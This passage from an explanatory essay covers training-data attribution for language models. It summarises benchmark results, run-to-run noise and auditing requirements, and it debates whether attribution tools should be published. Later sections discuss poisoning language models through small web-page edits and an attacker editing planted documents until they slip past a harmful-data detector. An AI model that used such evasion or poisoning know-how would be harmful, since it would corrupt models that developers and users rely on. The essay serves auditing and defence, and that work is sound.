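*Under the Influence* used small models. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* traced about 5,400 facts through 365 million passages for an 8-billion-parameter model. BM25 ranked a passage stating the fact in its top ten for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar.

TrackStar did best when the test was how much a passage affected the model. One more training step on a passage from its top ten raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11% on average, compared with 0.83% for BM25. This test favours gradient methods because it measures almost exactly what they estimate. It also measures only how a passage would change the finished model, so it can miss the passages from which the model first learned the fact, which an auditor would want to find.

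Some of the rankings were clearly wrong. For example, when the model correctly named Detroit as the city where Cadillac was formed, TrackStar ranked a page about a comics podcast first.

The same paper shows that testing on a small pool can be misleading. On its scale, a method scores 1 if it always ranks a sentence stating the fact first. TRAK scored 0.401 when each fact had 300 irrelevant candidates, but 0.001 when the pool held 19.6 million sentences. Much of this failure came from details of TRAK's design that other methods avoid, but the test with 300 candidates did not reveal it.

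Other behaviours may have no single source. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) ranks 5 million pretraining documents for two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The top 500 documents (0.01%) often contained the answers to factual questions, and Sindlinger and colleagues report that they did so for 30% to 55% of the questions.

The answers to mathematical questions did not appear there, and individual documents had much less influence on the models' reasoning. A document that influenced one calculation usually influenced others of the same type, which suggests that the models had learned a method from many examples. If the health assistant miscalculates a dose, an audit may therefore find no particular document that caused the error.

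### Three tasks in one benchmark

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested attribution on choosing training data, finding toxic examples and tracing facts. The results for choosing data are a reason not to read too much into the first calculation. In short pretraining runs with a 1-billion-parameter model, every method beat random selection, but only by 0.3 to 1.0 points. At the later of two stages, a classifier of educational value had the highest average score, 50.6, compared with 50.3 for gradient similarity and 49.8 for random data.

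When used to choose data for fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, LESS averaged 61.2 on three tests, slightly below random selection's 61.8. The best method, at 63.0, compared the model's internal representations of the text and needed about half as much computation. Weak scores can be useful, but only if they correlate with value, which the developer has to check.

For the second task, Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. They measured average precision, which is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above every harmless one. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, LESS scored 0.695 and EK-FAC scored 0.609. They then added safe examples that resembled the unsafe ones, such as refusals of toxic requests. The scores fell to 0.481 for LESS and 0.334 for EK-FAC, while the score for the classifier WildGuard barely changed, from 0.827 to 0.817.

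This is a serious weakness in an audit. On the health forum, the equivalent mistake would be accusing a pharmacist who quoted a false claim to correct it. A developer who deleted the same post when choosing training data would lose only one good example out of thousands.

The third task removed BM25's usual advantage in tracing facts by changing names in the supporting text, for example replacing Microsoft with Google, so that the relevant documents shared fewer words with the question. For the same Llama model, BM25 found 24% of the relevant documents in its top 50, and gradient similarity found 58%.

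With an 8-billion-parameter model, gradient similarity nearly always ranked a relevant document first, but its top 50 results included only 63% of the relevant documents. An investigator could therefore use it to find a good first lead, but not to compile a complete list.

### The same data can produce different models

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reported that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep, wide ones. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) returned to those experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* because the cause was still unclear, and examined the procedures researchers use to check the estimates. One cause is that real networks break the formula's assumptions. Another is that retraining, the usual standard of accuracy, varies randomly from run to run.

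*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. Removing one example from a large dataset changes that distribution only slightly. Retraining a single model without the example, a kind of test the paper describes as "not broken, just noisy", therefore reveals almost nothing about it.

Because of the noise, detecting the effect of one document can take thousands of training runs. Suppose the health assistant's rate of false answers has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between training seeds, and removing one forum post lowers the average rate by half a percentage point. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 1,570 runs with the post and 1,570 without it. If removing a whole group of posts lowers the average rate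 by 5 points, about 16 runs with the group and 16 without it are enough.

An average can also hide an effect that matters. In a small example by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, removing one data point hardly changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) compares two suspect examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, and removing the second raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. The average gain is the same, but the first is the better one to remove if you retrain once, and the second is better if you train many models and keep the best.

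The scores also vary between runs. Panda and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of two images. One image scored high when it came early in training and much lower when it came later. Scores can agree more closely in fine-tuning. Paulo and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.8 between seeds, but even at that level, two normally distributed sets of scores would share only about 56% of their top tenth.

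To account for this randomness, Panda and colleagues define an example's influence by how easily a hypothesis test could determine, from the target's value alone, whether the model had trained on the example. Their measure, μ, is the distance in standard deviations between the target's distributions with and without the example. At a 5% false alarm rate, the test detects the example's absence 26% of the time when μ is 1 and 91% of the time when μ is 3.

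Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs. An algorithm can estimate it from a single run by comparing the gradients of batches with and without a given example at each step. This algorithm found poisoned examples that shifted the opinions of Llama-3.1-8B. The estimate assumes that the steps of one run are nearly independent, so an auditor should still check an important result with separate runs.

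### What an audit needs beyond a ranking

Matlin and colleagues distinguish five questions about attribution, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Question | Evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Attribution scores for a stated target and change to the data | Whether the same data would be useful in later training |
| What might explain the contribution? | Reading the documents and comparing rival explanations | Whether the model really depends on the pattern the reader sees |
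| Does the relationship predict new outcomes? | Predictions tested on evidence not used to make them | Whether changing the data would have the predicted effect |
| Does changing the data help? | A comparison that isolates the change and checks for side effects | Whether the explanation was right, and whether the change works elsewhere |
| How does the data shape the model's computation? | A separately tested account linking data, internal representations and behaviour | Which data to choose next |

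These have no fixed order. A developer can act on the fourth alone, since a better model is useful even if nobody knows why it improved. An auditor starts with the first, but needs an experiment like the fourth to show that the suspected data made a difference. The auditor usually also has to explain how it did.

The auditor has to state the counterfactual behind the finding. "The forum caused the harm" could mean that the assistant would have answered correctly without the forum, or with a textbook in its place. It also matters which other answer the auditor compares against. In the test by Sindlinger and colleagues, ranking sentences by their influence on "himself" alone worked much worse than ranking them by their influence on the difference between "himself" and "herself". An auditor should likewise ask why the assistant called the drug safe instead of unsafe, which requires writing out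 the correct answer.

Every estimate needs an error bar, and the auditor should report an effect's sign and size separately from its rank. Matlin and colleagues warn that effects can be close to zero or have the wrong sign even when the rank correlation is good. They suggest checking whether results are stable when the wording of the question, the checkpoint and the method's assumptions vary. If the training data identified as the main cause changes when the pregnant user phrases the question differently, the finding is too weak to publish.

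It is harder to show that the test found every responsible document. In the second calculation, it missed 10 of the 100, leaving them among the almost 990,000 documents it cleared. Reading 1,000 of the cleared documents at random would have about a 1% chance of finding even one. Finding none would show only that probably fewer than about 3,000 remain. Removing the flagged documents and retraining is a better check, because if the harmful answer persists, something else is enough to cause it.

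That would not rule out the flagged documents as a cause, since two sources can each be enough on their own. The auditor could test this by removing each source separately, then both together, and comparing the results with runs that leave out random documents. For a fine-tuning set of 6,000 forum answers, 32 runs are affordable. For pretraining, 32 runs of the largest Olmo 3 model would cost about $88 million, so an auditor would have to use a smaller model or repeat only the end of training, and disclose this.

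### When the difference is smaller

The two calculations assume that errors are random, so they overstate how much error is tolerable when choosing data. A systematic error affects every choice in the same direction, and adding more documents doesn't reduce it. If scores have a correlation of 0.3 with both value and overconfidence, keeping the top 10% of the data raises the average of each by 0.53 standard deviations. If the developer then uses the resulting model to score data for the next one, the bias may grow with each round. Choosing data for a model with a billion users could therefore do more harm than a mistaken audit of one answer.

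Less accurate scores can also be enough for an audit that only has to produce leads. The test that was right less than 1% of the time still cut the pool from a million documents to 10,089 and made responsible documents 89 times as common. At a minute each, a person could read those in about 168 hours, compared with almost 17,000 hours for the full pool. If the investigator treats the flagged documents as leads and looks for independent evidence, false alarms waste time but don't harm anyone.

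Reading only the top of the list is risky, however. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) measured how well the gradients of a few training examples could be combined to reproduce the gradient of the output being explained. The highest-ranked examples often did worse than random ones, because they tended to be outliers or to repeat one another. The measure may exaggerate this problem, since it requires the examples' weights to add up to one, which penalises examples with large gradients. Choosing examples that also represent the rest of the top 100 gave better results, and would give an investigator reading forum posts a wider range of leads.

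The accuracy needed to pay people for their data falls between the two cases. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that wrong scores could lead to unfair compensation and unwarranted blame. If the errors are mostly random, they will largely cancel out for a publisher with 10,000 documents, so its total payment could be about right. The payment to someone who wrote a single forum answer would depend mostly on luck, because there would be no other scores to offset the error.

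## Should scalable attribution tools be published?

Researchers who build an attribution tool have to decide who may use it. A public release will reach people who want to audit models, people who want to make them more capable, and perhaps a few who want to corrupt them. *Differential technology development* (2022), a working paper from the University of Oxford, offers a principle for such decisions, which is that governments, funders and companies should try to delay technologies that raise risk and speed up those that lower it, such as defences and safer substitutes. The paper's main precedent is low-emission energy. Sandbrink et al (2024) make the same case under a new name in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, adding that the idea is only useful if someone can foresee a technology's effects and influence its timing, which they think is sometimes possible.

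It isn't obvious whether a new attribution tool belongs with safety or capability research, because the same formula serves both. Much of the technology is also already public. Bergson, the library from Quirke and colleagues, is open source, as are kronfluence, which computes influence scores with EK-FAC, and LogIX, which uses LoGra's compressed gradients. Withholding a new tool would therefore keep only its improvements over these libraries from other people.

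### The same argument about interpretability

Safety researchers have already had a similar debate about mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) favour publishing by default, because alignment probably needs many people building on one another's work, newcomers can't read privately circulated documents, and researchers check their results more carefully when strangers will read them.

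Their main worry is that understanding a network makes it easier to improve. They knew of two papers on more capable models that cited an interpretability finding as a core motivation. They also expect tools to become more useful for capabilities as they become more useful for alignment, so the lack of harm to date may only mean that the tools don't work well yet. They recommend showing work with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people first, and publishing the rest widely. They think techniques for detecting something inside a model are usually less risky than basic insights into how networks function.

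The researchers consulted on this question disagreed widely. One thought that publishing almost everything was straightforwardly good. Nate Soares wanted a community that shares results freely among its members but not with anyone else. Stephen Casper argued that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it.

Replies to the post were just as divided. One commenter argued that publishing must help safety's relative progress because so many fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities. Another answered that it is "all one tech tree" and that few deep insights help people control a system without also helping them build a stronger one. A third quoted the argument that tools get better because thousands of people use them, complain and fix small things. On this view, advancing capabilities by six months would be worth it if everyone could then look inside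 their models fairly easily, and did.

People also dispute how much interpretability has improved models. A response to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* says its author knows of no advance inspired by interpretability that has contributed to a state-of-the-art model. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* treats the study of attention mechanisms as interpretability and credits it with many fundamental improvements. The disagreement is partly about what counts as interpretability.

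Attribution can improve capabilities much more directly than interpretability can. An interpretability finding helps only if it gives someone an idea for a better network and the idea works, whereas a developer can sort documents by attribution score and start training on the best ones the same day. Interpretability's record is therefore weak evidence that publishing attribution tools is safe. Attribution's own results are better evidence, and they show modest gains for general-purpose models once researchers count the full compute.

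### Reasons to publish

Outside auditors can use an attribution method only if its inventors share it, and a hospital can't tell whether an audit was sound if nobody outside the developer has tested the tool used for it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes attribution as a promising way to trace safety failures to particular training content, but warns that the methods often miss relevant examples and that different methods are designed around different ideals. Outsiders can find such faults only if they can run the methods.

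Public code has already exposed at least one apparent error in this field, since RegMix's proxy models seem to be larger than reported. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues describe a similar case in interpretability. Two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third study showed that both were partly right but had used methods too different to compare.

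Publishing these tools also helps small developers defend against poisoning. They know their own data and model far better than an outside attacker does, so a public tool is more useful to them than to the attacker. If only the largest companies had one, small developers would have the weakest defences, even though they depend most on text from strangers.

### Reasons to hold back

The same information advantage helps companies that want more capable models. They have the training data and the processors, so they can use a more efficient data-selection method as soon as they read about it. Outside safety researchers can't use the same code to trace the behaviour of these companies' models, because the companies don't publish the data.

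Large companies already have the storage and compute for attribution at pretraining scale. In mid-2024, Cheng and colleagues estimated that 60 billion pretraining sequences, compressed to 16,384 numbers each, would fill about a petabyte, and judged both the storage and the computation feasible for a large laboratory. They expected accurate attribution on the largest models in two to five years, or between mid-2026 and mid-2029. They judged that, for large-scale risk, the social benefits are marginal, the acceleration of capabilities is a clear negative, and the benefits for alignment are substantial but only potential. They think the benefits will probably outweigh the harm in the long run, though the harm would come first.

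Safety users may also be slow to adopt the tools. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023) reports that the practitioners interviewed were generally unaware of attribution and didn't use it even where it suited their work. The evidence is old and comes from people who build ordinary machine-learning systems, but a hospital's auditor is unlikely to adopt the tools faster than an AI company's data team. Slow adoption could also be a reason for researchers to publish the tools and then teach people to use them.

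A release is hard to reverse, and a record of harmless releases is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Hobbhahn and Chan point out that a few findings account for most of the impact, good or bad. If one release in seven did serious harm, there would still be about a 5% chance that twenty in a row were harmless. Even a long harmless run also reveals little about how much damage a harmful release would do.

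Efficiency matters more now because better methods account for so much of AI progress. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with under 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, credits rapid algorithmic progress for this, but none of it is evidence that training-data attribution contributed.

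Some of the progress also came from reinforcement learning, which attribution methods barely cover. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, and Radar Digital uses them to illustrate the effect of reinforcement learning. In 2024, *Foundational Challenges* reported no known theoretically grounded attribution method for reinforcement learning. A better tool for choosing pretraining text would therefore speed up only part of the progress.

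### Three releases compared

General arguments don't settle whether a particular tool should be released, so it helps to ask who would gain from the release, what they could already do without it, and whether the safety use needs the same details as the harmful one. The three releases discussed next are invented examples.

If a team could compute influence scores just as accurately with a tenth of the usual compute, most of the benefit would go to whoever holds trillions of tokens. For a fine-tuning set like the one Reddy and colleagues searched, the cost would fall from about $16 to $1.60, a saving too small to matter to an auditor. For the pretraining data of the largest Olmo 3 model, where scoring costs about as much as training, the method could save almost $2.5 million.

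Companies that train large models may already have similar tools. For example, Anthropic researchers led the 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues. A leading laboratory with a good private tool would gain little from a published one, while its competitors may gain a lot. Researchers who study fully open models, such as Olmo, would also gain, and they are the main outsiders who could use the method for safety at this scale. They need the same details as a company choosing training data, so withholding those details from companies would also prevent these researchers from using the method.

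Suppose the second team releases code that ranks fine-tuning examples by their contribution to dangerous medical advice, along with the target directions it uses. The health assistant's developer would gain most, since a content classifier can miss a fluent false answer. Someone who wants a harmful model could reverse the ranking, but they can already do substantial damage without it. When Luo and colleagues rewrote training answers as statements of compliance, choosing the answers at random did about half as much damage to the model's HarmBench score as choosing them by influence.

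The more serious problem is that an attacker could run planted documents through the detector and edit them until they pass. Hobbhahn and Chan similarly worry that developers might train against tests for deception, and suggest keeping some tests in reserve. The team could publish the code and directions, while each developer keeps its own threshold and a private set of planted examples to check whether the detector still works.

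**A poisoning demonstration.** The third team shows that small edits to a few hundred web pages can change what a language model recommends. Publishing the result alerts developers to a real weakness but also teaches attackers how to exploit it. Anyone who can plant openly harmful examples could already corrupt a model during fine-tuning, so the attack mainly adds stealth. To respond, developers need to know which kind of page the team edited, how many edits it took and whether the effect survived later training. They also need poisoned samples to test their filters on, but not the program that writes new ones.

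Rosser and colleagues released the code for Infusion, their attack based on small edits. The attack worked so poorly on language models that withholding the code would have protected almost nobody. There would be a stronger case for withholding an attack that worked reliably on a model in commercial use.

| Release | Who gains most | What they could already do | Does the safety use need the same detail? |
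|---|---|---|---|
| Faster estimator | Developers with large private datasets | Score small sets cheaply and large ones at great expense | Yes |
| Harmful-data detector | Developers who fine-tune on other people's text | Use content classifiers and language-model judges | Mostly, apart from thresholds and reserved tests |
| Poisoning demonstration | Developers if they can respond, otherwise attackers | Plant openly harmful examples | No, samples and measurements are enough |

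The case for release is strongest for the detector, and the demonstration can be released in parts. The estimator is the hardest to judge, but publishing it is probably fine given the gains measured so far. If a team found that the estimator had a large advantage over low-compute filters on a big model, with total compute matched, it would have good reason to consult others before publishing.

### What researchers say about their own work

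Matlin and colleagues, who ask developers to steer pretraining with attribution, are unusually direct about misuse. They call their approach dual-use and require every change to the data to stay within safety limits, so a gain in capability, such as a better exam score, can't compensate for an unacceptable rise in harmful answers. They add that a document's measured contribution is never permission for a developer to train on contested data.

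These rules are sensible for a developer who adopts the whole proposal, but they don't bind anyone who uses the method without the limits. A dual-use statement would help readers more if it also covered who is likely to benefit first and what the release adds to existing code.

Even sorting research into safety and capability is difficult. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) tries to define which uses of compute a limit on AI progress should cover. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research, and they treat work that needs little compute as negligible. By that reasoning, searching 6,000 forum posts for the source of a bad answer would fall outside the limit. Scoring a whole pretraining set might well fall within it, even if a company called the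 work an audit.

### Evaluations before recipes

A team can publish how well an attribution method works before explaining how to build it. The team might release a small training set with planted examples, the results of retraining without those examples, and the method's error rates. Other researchers could then test their own tools on the same set. Auditors would learn what accuracy to expect, and developers would learn that a better way to choose data exists, but not how to build it.

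OpenAI and Anthropic have recently done something similar by sharing pretraining loss figures, and they didn't have to publish their training recipes to do it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who admits that publishing the company's figures gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but considers shared safety measures more urgent. Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

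If a team withholds the code for its attribution tool, outsiders can't reproduce its results and so can't check them. The team should at least let an independent group run the code on new data, including data chosen to make it fail.

### Auditors inside the laboratory

Auditors can also work inside the company, where the data are. Cheng and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to let qualified auditors run attribution queries, which would be easier than reviewing the whole dataset. They think public access is much less likely, partly because the US government would not want to help Chinese competitors.

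Companies have begun to allow outsiders to examine their models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluator access to their most capable internal models in early 2026, including the models' raw reasoning. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out Anthropic's plan to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access to data and systems comparable to that of its own risk teams. For an attribution audit, the auditor needs the training data, saved checkpoints and enough compute to retrain without a suspect group of examples, as well as the model itself.

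What the company shows the auditor can determine the finding. Cheng and colleagues propose protecting private data either by leaving private documents out of the results or by naming each document's source without showing its text. Suppose attribution ranks ten documents as the most likely causes of the false claim about the drug, seven from a licensed textbook and three from the forum. If the company leaves out the textbook, the auditor sees three forum answers and blames the forum. If it instead names the source of all ten documents, the auditor knows where to look but can't tell whether a forum answer repeats the false claim or corrects it. To assign blame, an auditor needs to read the text, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

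The auditor should also test the company's tool. They could write fifty documents about an invented drug, have the company add them to a small fine-tuning run, and use the tool to trace the model's knowledge of the drug. If the tool can't find those documents, its failure to find a cause for the real error is weak evidence that the training data didn't cause it.

Even an auditor with full access may not be able to publish much. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and list what it couldn't discuss. The same objection would often apply to attribution results, since other developers could use a list of the documents from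 which a model learned something useful to choose their own training data. Before starting an audit, auditors should negotiate the right to report redactions.

### Delay, and what to build instead

Delaying publication is useful if someone acts during the delay. Three months' notice of a poisoning attack might let a dataset's maintainers fix the vulnerability and search for documents already planted. Delaying a faster influence estimator mostly postpones its good and bad uses together, unless auditors and researchers working on open models get it first. Setting a release date in advance keeps the delay from becoming permanent.

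Sharing results only within a trusted group is difficult in practice. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post favoured the idea but, when asked how it would work, could suggest little beyond keeping results inside one research group, and imagined a preprint server where authors choose their readers. A small group can keep results secret more easily, but outsiders then can't find mistakes in them.

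Neel Nanda, one of the researchers Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, thinks the choice of research matters more than the decision to publish it. Attribution researchers can choose between two different problems. Rough scores are enough for choosing data, but an audit needs more accurate ones, and an auditor with only a few suspect documents can spend far more time on each. Researchers who want to favour safety can work on the auditor's problem first. For example, a method that takes an hour per document to establish whether a forum answer caused a harmful reply would be valuable in an investigation but almost useless for choosing pretraining data.
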